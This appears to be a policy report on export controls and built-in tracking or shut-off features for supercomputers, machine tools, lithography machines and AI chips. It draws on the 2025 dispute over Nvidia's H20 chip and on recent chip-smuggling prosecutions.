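Under President George H. W. Bush, the United States and Japan applied safeguards to any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 1993 American companies were selling desktop workstations near that speed, and complained that the rules treated ordinary office equipment as supercomputers. In the autumn of 1993 the Clinton administration raised the definition of a supercomputer roughly tenfold, to 2,000 MTOPS. In a 1999 review published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the government predicted that machines of that speed would be on sale in the tens of thousands within months, and that a single processor chip would exceed it by early 2000.

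Customers could also upgrade or combine small computers. An American electronics trade group compared a workstation to "a Lego set" that customers could turn into a supercomputer by replacing its circuit board with one that had faster processors. In 1998 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory connected 70 ordinary processors into a cluster that performed almost 38,000 MTOPS, more than five times the speed at which a civilian buyer in Russia or China needed a licence. The work took four days and cost about $150,000.

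The theoretical speed of a cluster could be misleading. Experts from industry and government agreed in 1997 that some problems would run well on linked computers, that others would need major software rewriting, and that on many problems a cluster could not match a purpose-built machine however the software was rewritten. The administration had used a Stanford University study to justify the looser rules. According to the study, buyers all over the world could already get computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, but GAO found no evidence for this. GAO concluded from its own survey that Russia, China and India could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. It also found no proof that any country had secretly upgraded an exported machine.

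The best-documented test of whether refusing to sell worked is India's attempt to buy a second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Washington argued for two years over how to prevent its use for weapons. India withdrew from the $10 million deal in December 1992, after Cray had built the machine, and Cray could not find another buyer. Meanwhile, India had set aside the same sum to develop its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, widely available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy and cost about $350,000. Two of the Param's first 14 buyers were Russian research institutes.

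American industry called this a disaster because India could use the Param in its nuclear programme without any restrictions. Milhollin concluded instead that having to build its own machine had made India's work harder. The Param's performance partly supports him. An engineer who helped move the weather centre's forecasting programs to the Param and two other Indian computers, and who later joined Silicon Graphics, said the Param's results were inexact. The head of the Param project said that the programs had been written for a Cray and that his machine still met its targets. Another team said in Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) that its computer, the Flosolver, matched the weather centre's Cray at a fortieth of the price. Yet by 1996 India's main nuclear research centre, which had a computer of its own, was planning to buy a Cray for high-speed work.

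GAO suggested modifying computers bound for Russia, China and similar destinations so that nobody could upgrade them beyond the licensed speed. The agencies never examined the idea, and GAO later closed the recommendation. American rules still required safeguard plans for some high-performance computers in August 2026, according to the copy on CustomsMobile.

### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

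A multi-axis machine tool can turn a cutter and a piece of metal in several directions at once, which lets it make turbine blades, car parts or missile components. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union large machines for shaping submarine propellers. The sale became an international scandal in 1987, and since then Japanese makers have had good reason to care where their products go.

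American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* describes an announcement by Mazak, another Japanese maker, that it had begun fitting relocation detectors to all its new machines. If someone moves a machine, the detector trips and the machine will not restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak. The company can then ask where the machine is and who has it. An honest owner who has moved the machine across the factory gets a code and can use the machine again.

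The detector only has to detect that the machine has moved, not where it has gone. A motion sensor needs its own power, because people unplug a machine before they lift it. A second kind of detector uses GPS. DMG MORI's *Export control* says that the company, a large German-Japanese maker, puts GPS-based devices on all its machines to detect relocation. GPS has the same weaknesses in a factory as in a data centre. Neither kind needs an internet connection, because an employee can send the maker the details and type in the code it sends back.

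Machine-tool makers had commercial reasons to be more willing than Nvidia to accept built-in controls. The lock mainly restricts second-hand sales, on which the maker normally earns nothing, whereas a location check on AI chips can lose the maker a first sale. The lock also brings resold machines back to the maker, which can then offer the new owner parts and service. Brian Papke, president of Mazak's American company, still acknowledged that some customers might be reluctant to buy a machine with a detector. Mazak fitted it to every new machine, so buyers could avoid it only by choosing another maker.

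Japan's economy ministry, METI, supplements the lock with controls on resale and relocation. In some cases, owners need its consent before they sell a machine, move it to another site or export it, according to the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024). The buyer agrees to this in a signed document that applies until the buyer sells or scraps the machine. Under the association's *For local subsidiaries and trading firms* (2024), a dealer who learns that a customer wants to resell must find out for the Japanese exporter where the machine is going and how the new owner will use it.

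An owner who breaks a signed promise may lose more than one machine. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (2024) cautions that the maker may also refuse to service the owner's other tools, even those used within the rules. For a car factory with dozens of Japanese machines, that could cost more than the profit on an illegal resale. The threat doesn't deter a company that has gone out of business. DMG MORI gives bankruptcy as one reason for its detectors, since the lock stays with the machine when nobody is left to keep the promise.

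The lock depends on the maker's honesty, so it would not have prevented the Toshiba sale, in which the maker itself broke the law. The detector also won't catch a shell company that gives a false purpose but installs the machine at its declared address. An owner could get around the lock by replacing the machine's control computer, which is a normal way to modernise an old machine tool, though this takes skilled work on each machine and can reduce its precision. Machine tools last for decades, and older ones have no detector.

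The war in Ukraine is difficult to use as evidence of how well relocation locks work. Russian arms factories have continued to use Japanese and German machine tools since 2022, but they bought many of these years earlier, so their use does not by itself prove that anyone defeated a lock. It does show that locks on new machines do not stop buyers from using machines they acquired before the political break, as long as they have spare parts and skilled staff.

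### ASML's reported shut-off

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines if China invaded Taiwan. The report said that TSMC, the main buyer of these machines, could also disable them, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion, and ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines. The companies and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, according to the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a reprint of the Bloomberg article.

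ASML may not need a special circuit to shut the machines off. They require regular servicing and software updates, and TNW (2024) reports that ASML could use those updates to stop them. Even if the command failed, an invader would have to keep the machines running without ASML's engineers and parts, a problem that smugglers of Cray supercomputers would also have faced. Relocation locks and location checks would not help if an army captured a factory, because the equipment would not have moved.

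### What changes when the product is an AI chip

Clark counted 944 Cray systems in use worldwide at the end of 1996, while millions of AI chips are in use now. The table gives rough figures for the products, except where the accounts above give exact ones.

| | Cray supercomputer | Multi-axis machine tool | ASML's most advanced machines | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in use | 944 in 1996 | Many thousands | Hundreds | Millions |
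| Size | Too heavy for some lifts | Usually several tonnes | About that of a bus | Fits in a suitcase |
| Typical price | $20 million for the XMP-14 sold to India | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars | Up to about €350 million | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Need for the maker | Engineers and spare parts on site | Parts, repairs, and a code after a move | Regular servicing and updates | Low once installed |
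| Resale | Owner could not keep or resell it under the usual licence | Common, with the maker's release | Difficult without ASML | Easy through resellers |

The owners of the largest data centres could easily afford on-site control, including guards, cameras and resident inspectors. A site with 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each contains $3 billion of hardware, 150 times the price of India's Cray. But a $20 million order, the price of that Cray, buys about 670 chips in some 80 servers, which the buyer could split among several rooms or sell to several customers. Supervising each small lot as closely as the Indian machine would cost far more in proportion, and the Commerce Department could not keep up with even 390 computers in 1998.

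AI chips also need much less from their maker. The first Cray-1 had a memory error about every eight hours, so Cray added error-correcting circuits to later machines. Modern GPUs seldom fail, and data centre staff can replace those that do. Cray's history shows how quickly on-site control can fade. Clark recalls that engineers stopped repairing circuit modules on site with the Y-MP, which followed the XMP. By the early 1990s, more reliable machines and remote support let Cray serve customers in four countries without resident staff. These changes pleased customers but removed people who might have noticed misuse.

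ASML's customers accept servicing because their machines would soon fail without it. Nvidia could create a similar dependence with expiring licences, but chip buyers would see that it served only to control the chip, and would have a stronger reason to object or look for a way round it.

A relocation lock is closer to what an AI chip could use. It would do nothing while the chip stayed in place, which avoids the frequent renewals that make expiring licences risky for honest owners. But a motion sensor could begin monitoring only after installation, so it would miss chips diverted in transit. To cover that period, the vendor could ship every chip locked and unlock it once the declared buyer had installed it, in effect issuing a single licence at the start of the chip's life.

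The sensor would also have to be in the same sealed package as the chip, because a thief could take the chips out of a server and leave behind any sensor installed there. It would need its own battery, which would have to last as long as the chip, and this would add to the cost of every chip. If a technician's routine work triggered the sensor, chips in legitimate data centres would lock too. Machine-tool makers can handle unlock requests one at a time, but moving a single hall of 10,000 chips would require 10,000 releases. The vendor would have to automate these without letting smugglers use the same system.

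India's experience suggests that refused or resentful buyers will look for substitutes, but AI chips would be harder to replace. The Param worked because its builders could buy fast processors on the open market and link them. An AI data centre already consists of thousands of linked chips, and the controlled product is the chip itself. A country could still link larger numbers of weaker chips that fall below the export thresholds, but it would need more electricity and networking. Making comparable chips would be difficult because of the chokepoints in fabrication and lithography.

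## China's accusation against Nvidia's H20 chip

In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials accused Nvidia of building tracking and remote shutdown functions into the H20, an AI chip that Chinese companies had just regained permission to buy. Nvidia said the chip had no such functions. The episode is the best available evidence on whether control features, or even talk of them, drive customers away.

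### A chip designed around the export rules

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits (Caixin Global, 2025). Its rated arithmetic speed was about 15% of the H100's, but its memory was faster, which made it useful for running trained models. The Trump administration still stopped H20 exports in April 2025, then reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

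Between those two decisions, Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which dealt with location and did not call for a kill switch. But researchers had also published designs for chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed, and Chinese officials could read those designs.

### The summons of 31 July 2025

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia's representatives. Chen points out in *For Nvidia* that the meeting came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington cleared the H20 for sale.

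In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, linked the lawmakers' demand to Cotton's bill.

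Neither point is evidence about the H20. Congress had not passed the bill, so it could not have required any feature in a chip already on sale. The regulator did not name the experts, cite a document or describe a test. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), it instead asked Nvidia to submit proof, but no company can prove with paperwork that a hidden feature does not exist.

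The claim about tracking had some basis. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes how a start-up had programmed an H100 to exchange messages with Google data centres and located it to within 500 km. But someone had to run that program on the machine and let its messages out. An H20 that secretly reported its position over the internet would have to send messages through the server's network connection, where a Chinese operator could record them, and the regulator produced no such recording.

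There was less evidence for the claim about remote shutdown. It may have come from research like Petrie's. Petrie argued that new firmware could make existing H100s require a licence, but this was a proposal, and Petrie did not suggest that Nvidia had already installed any such feature.

Readers commenting on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) found practical problems with the accusation. A GPU does not handle a computer's network connection, so a stop command would never reach it in a data centre that blocked outside traffic. Requiring the chip to get regular permission to keep running would work offline, but the owner would notice the demands for renewal. One reader quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who was "skeptical" because the announcement lacked detail.

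The Chinese government could have examined the chips more closely than its statement suggests. A state laboratory can take a sample of chips apart and look for unexpected circuits, such as a radio. Firmware is harder to check because Nvidia writes and signs it. Owners can use attestation to confirm which version is running, but not to learn everything that version does. Outsiders therefore had no proof of a backdoor and only Nvidia's word that the firmware contained none. Fortune (2025) reported that a company spokesperson told the Associated Press that the chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

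### Nvidia's case against any kill switch

In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, David Reber Jr. argues that a built-in switch is a single point of failure, whereas good security layers several protections so that no one flaw can bring a system down. Hackers and hostile states would look for the switch, and Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as in AI data centres. Governments and companies worked together to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws when researchers found them in ordinary processors, and Reber thinks it would be perverse to start adding flaws on purpose.

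Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, which the US National Security Agency promoted as a way to encrypt communications while the government kept a means of reading them. He writes that researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and that the government's access undermined users' confidence. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. The example therefore supports the argument that owners will defeat a control at least as strongly as the argument that criminals will seize it.

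Reber's argument is strong against a secret command that anyone with the right code could send, but weaker against an expiring licence, because a hacker would have no command to forge. An attacker could still block the licence's renewals. A rule limited to data-centre accelerators would also leave out most of the scanners and cars on Reber's list. His warning about single points of failure applies to whoever holds the signing key, which is why some designs divide the key among several states.

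Reber also rejects the comparison with "find my phone" and remote wiping on smartphones, because those are optional software features that the user controls. He does not object to software that monitors a GPU with the owner's knowledge and consent. Four months later, Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence as an opt-in service of this kind. The foreign neoclouds that must now use it know about the tracking but no longer have a free choice.

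### Beijing discourages the H20, then rations the H200

In the weeks after Nvidia's denial, the Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had gone further and told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to nearly zero, according to Fadilpasic's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026).

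In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's rated speed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In November 2026, a House committee released licence records for the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD. All four are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after getting their licences.

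Few of these chips reached China at first, because Beijing was now holding them up. In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number if they stated how many they wanted and why (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). A few days later Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

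Deliveries of H200 chips to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. Each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

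Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 80,000 chips.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sellers asked Washington for permission to export | 3.4 million |
| Washington approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Beijing was reportedly willing to let in, July 2026 | Possibly under 200,000 |
| Nvidia sold, August to October 2026 (estimate) | About 80,000 |

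Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the chip sales to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. On 17 November Colette Kress, the finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips there. She did not say why or for how long, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Nvidia set up a committee on export controls the same day. Nvidia has never had permission to sell its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips in China.

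Nvidia can afford to stop selling H200s to China. The $2.4 billion was 2.2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter, and the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. Customers in China and Hong Kong still accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue, or $11 billion, so they were evidently buying much more than licensed H200s.

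### Did talk of tracking drive China away?

Opponents of control features argue that foreign buyers will not trust a chip that someone else can monitor or disable and will switch to other suppliers, so the United States will weaken its control over chip supply by trying to use it. Transformer's article on location verification took this worry seriously and said the tracking bill appeared to have fuelled the Chinese authorities' concerns.

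The order of events fits the argument badly. China turned away the H20 in 2025, when the Chip Security Act was a new bill and Nvidia had no tracking service. It let in some H200s in the summer of 2026, after a House committee had approved the bill and Nvidia had launched Fleet Intelligence. If fear of tracking had been the main reason for refusing American chips, the refusals should have hardened. What had improved was the chip on offer. Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training AI models while it kept self-sufficiency as its goal, analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*

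The security concern may still have been sincere. Officials gave their strongest warnings about government and national security work, where a hidden switch would do the most harm, and a year later they still cited cybersecurity among their reasons for limiting H200 purchases. The United States treats Huawei's network equipment with similar suspicion. A government can distrust a foreign chip and also find that distrust useful in trade negotiations or in promoting its own industry, and the Chinese statements don't show how much each motive mattered.

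American export policy gave Chinese companies a simpler reason to look elsewhere. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them in July, and bills now before Congress would bar Blackwell sales for at least 18 months. A company planning a data centre has to consider whether it can buy the same chips next year. Unlike a ban, a location check would leave the buyer with a working chip, so if location checks led Washington to permit more sales, they could slow the move to other suppliers.

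Even so, the debate did harm before anyone built anything. The regulator was able to quote American lawmakers and experts against an American company, and Nvidia was accused of having a kill switch even though it refused to add one.

### How good the Chinese replacements are

Those who think China would have replaced foreign chips anyway can point to a long history of US restrictions. Kellerman notes that in 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American technology, years before anyone proposed a location check for GPUs. Every later restriction has strengthened the case for domestic suppliers. Zhang (2026), in *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, quotes Chinese experts who expect further US limits to spur more Chinese innovation, but the article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper unlikely to print the opposite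 view.

The H20 was fairly easy to replace because Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, was rated about five times as fast. Nvidia's best chips were much harder to replace, since the 910C had only about a third of the speed of a Blackwell chip. Nvidia also had the advantage of software that most AI developers already knew.

The other difficulty was making enough chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though as an official defending export controls, he had reason to choose a low figure. Transformer wrote that Chinese manufacturers reportedly planned to triple output in 2026, and another designer, Cambricon, was growing quickly. If Huawei tripled Kessler's figure, it would make 600,000 chips, fewer than the number of H200-class chips Washington had approved for China.

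By August 2026 domestic chips dominated the Chinese market, according to James. This was partly because Beijing's import limits left companies with little else to buy. The applications to export 3.4 million chips are a better sign of what Chinese companies would have bought if both governments had let them, though sellers may have applied to export more than they expected to be approved.

American control over the supply of AI chips has therefore weakened most inside China, where location checks were never likely to apply for long. Kellerman argues that any power the United States gains from tracking would disappear if Chinese designers caught up. Those designers would also need factories to make their chips, and Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. As long as Chinese companies are applying for American chips to relieve a shortage, Huawei will have few of its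 own to sell abroad.

### Buyers with fewer alternatives

Europeans worry about depending on an ally. In 2025 a false rumour spread that the United States had put a kill switch in the F-35 fighter jet, which many European air forces fly. But Kellerman quotes a former American defence official who explained that the jet needs maintenance, software updates and targeting data that pass through the United States, which could withhold them. Kellerman fears something similar for AI chips, because the American government could subpoena a vendor's location records or, in wartime, plausibly order the vendor to disable chips.

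European governments are unlikely to respond by buying from Huawei, which several have restricted in their phone networks. Their alternative is to make more chips at home, but progress is slow. The European Union wants 20% of world chip production by 2030 but is on course for 11.7%, according to an estimate Kellerman cites. Its planned €30 billion of "gigafactories", large AI data centres, were still mostly unfunded in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Europe has some leverage through ASML, so unlike most buyers it could bargain over the terms of a control feature.

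Gulf governments with money and cheap energy have so far accepted American conditions to get better chips, rather than rely on less intrusive Chinese suppliers. G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, said in 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

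India's history with Cray suggests that it would resent control and might build a substitute, even an inferior one. But India left Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021 after a deadly clash on the Chinese border, so it would probably not buy Chinese AI chips instead. The warning about an exodus to Huawei applies best to South-East Asia, where governments try to trade with both sides. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project to install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Malaysia and its neighbours now face American licensing for advanced chips, and Nvidia's tracking requirement covers their neoclouds. Whether those customers leave will be better evidence than China's response to the H20, because tracking will be in force.

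### What an owner could inspect

A chip's owner can inspect a location check but might learn of a hidden switch only when the chip stopped. When the check uses timed questions, the chip's messages pass through the owner's server, so the owner can record each one and confirm that it contains only what the published design allows. The owner can also disconnect the check and keep using the chip.

Publishing the source code for the check would extend this assurance to the software, because outsiders could compile the code and compare the result with the version Nvidia had signed. Fleet Intelligence is already open source, but the firmware underneath it is closed.

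Open hardware plans, which the FlexHEG designers favour, would help less on their own, because someone would still have to check sample chips against the plans. A large state could do this itself, but Malaysia might have to rely on a trusted third party.

Joint custody of signing keys matters only if someone can disable the chip. It would help states with a key more than those without, and most buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia would probably have none. With location checks, those buyers would gain more from control over the records. A neutral body could run the landmark servers, or the chip could certify only that it was somewhere permitted. Either would partly address the European fear of a subpoena.

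None of this would have helped the H20 much in China. Publishing code might have answered the cyber regulator's questions, but Chinese officials would still have wanted Huawei to get the orders.

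## How chips were smuggled, and what a location check would have caught

While Beijing was limiting legal imports of Nvidia chips, smugglers were bringing in others that Washington had banned from export to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has the most detailed estimate, puts the computing power smuggled in by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's.

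The people American prosecutors have charged allegedly used false paperwork, companies in South-East Asia and, in one case, thousands of fake servers. They did not need to tamper with any chips, because the chips had no location check.

### What the estimates rest on

Epoch AI combined two estimates. For one, it listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips with the power of 282,000 H100s. It reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a middle figure of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

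For the other estimate, it began with dealers who sell smuggled chips inside China, where the trade is legal. Based on newspaper investigations, it assumed that between 38 and 150 dealers operated in 2024 and that most sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips that users smuggled in for themselves. The middle figure was 700,000 chips, and the combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

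The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's middle guess is a quarter, partly because researchers have found similar rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but Epoch allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If 200,000 H100s' worth of the alleged diversions were real, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%.

Supermicro's servers and the chips missing from Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, also account for 89% of the computing power in the listed cases. Most of the allegations have not been proved in court, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. The evidence is firmer in the much smaller Hao Global case, where a plea deal supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China.

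Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated the equivalent of 452,000 H100s through 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates are not fully independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for counting dealers. All these figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally lawful.

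### Supermicro's servers and the dummies

In the largest and best-documented case, prosecutors in Manhattan in March 2026 charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server maker, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. The indictment does not name the company, but it is widely believed to be Supermicro, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

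The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the defendants had a company in South-East Asia order servers as if for its own use. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors trace at least $510 million worth to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, and allege that most of the rest went there too.

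When the server maker audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which looked like the originals but did not work. They reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers between boxes and dummies. One defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

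Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to smuggle and to obstruct justice. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what the others did. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

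If a location check had existed and buyers had been given 90 days after delivery to connect their chips, servers sent straight on to China would never have connected from the declared site. Any diverted in 2024 would have been overdue by the end of March 2025, a few weeks before the $510 million wave. The dummies would not have passed the check, because a replica, whatever its label, has no device key to sign a landmark server's challenge.

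The buyer could still have claimed that its data centre was not ready, but that excuse would have become hard to believe. Epoch AI estimates that the orders contained about 80,000 chips, and prosecutors allege that the buyer had no room to store or use that many. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a building too small for the chips it supposedly holds is a sign of a violation, even if the inspector has no list of serial numbers.

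The alarm would also have had to reach the right people. The Chip Security Act would make companies report failed checks to BIS, but a senior vice-president of the exporter is among the accused, and the dummies were meant to fool its compliance staff. An alarm sent directly to BIS would have been harder to explain away. BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment, so the time a check would have saved should be counted only up to the date of that hold, which may have been well before March 2026.

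### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia's own staff catalogued equipment at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The gap of about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, does not prove diversion, because the chips could also be in storage or in transit.

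Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed during a site visit, when the company would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, though other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. American officials are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

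Restricted chips have since turned up in China at companies linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. On 27 November 2026, The Business Times reported that a data centre there had installed a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs (*Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte (Bonifacic, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, 2026). Five days later, the New York Times reported that nearly 400 Nvidia servers had gone to companies linked to Huang in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui (The Straits Times, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, 2026).

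The reports connect this equipment to Alice Huang but don't show that it came from Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips. At eight chips each, 400 servers would hold 3,200 chips, about 6% of those missing.

These findings were the background to the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*. The only witness was Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated as chief executive eleven days after he resigned. Asked about diversion, he said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of something he had long denied.

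When Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having lied, he answered that he still believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, Mollman reports. He blamed a complicated supply chain, said he was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press, and gave no estimate of the scale of the smuggling. His testimony therefore confirms that smuggling happens but is little help in choosing between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

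Senators also wanted to know what the government had known. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

With a location check, about 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips might have responded normally and 50,000 might not have responded at all. But chips in unopened boxes can't respond either, so a check cannot distinguish a boxed chip in Malaysia from a box with no chip in it. The next step would have been to choose a few boxes at random, plug in the servers and have the chips sign a message. If Megaspeed had refused that as well, BIS would have had strong grounds to stop every seller from supplying it.

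### Earthmade Computer and a Florida case

Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, is accused of a simpler scheme. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on an indictment for conspiracy to break export law, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers, shipped them to Malaysia and Singapore with false documents naming acceptable users, and then sent them on to China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each server held eight.

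Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shipping companies rarely spend that much on AI servers, so a bank or an auditor could have asked questions at the time. The arrest came two years after the last of those payments.

A location check might have shortened the delay, because data-centre chips that Earthmade shipped in 2023 would have been overdue for a check by the end of March 2024. But if the law relied on exporters to register chips and report any that missed a check, Lui, the exporter and alleged smuggler, would have been responsible for reporting himself. BIS would have needed a list of serial numbers from the chip's designer to compare with what Earthmade declared. Rajaraman and colleagues report that the shipments also included gaming cards, but their own location check is meant for data centres and similar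 business sites.

In a much smaller, earlier case from Florida, the Department of Justice announced charges in November 2025 against four people, Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, over exports from September 2023 onwards. Prosecutors allege that they sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia or Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s.

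The check might not have worked on the A100, because the prototype ran on the newer H100 and the A100 may lack the parts it needs. Even if it had worked, a 90-day deadline would have expired in January 2025 at the earliest, as the second shipment was finishing. That would have been too late to save any of the 400 chips.

| Case | Legal position | What a check would probably have shown | First alarm with a 90-day deadline | What happened instead |
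|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's servers | One guilty plea, one denial, one defendant a fugitive when charged | Silence | By March 2025, for 2024 deliveries | Charges in March 2026, after a BIS hold |
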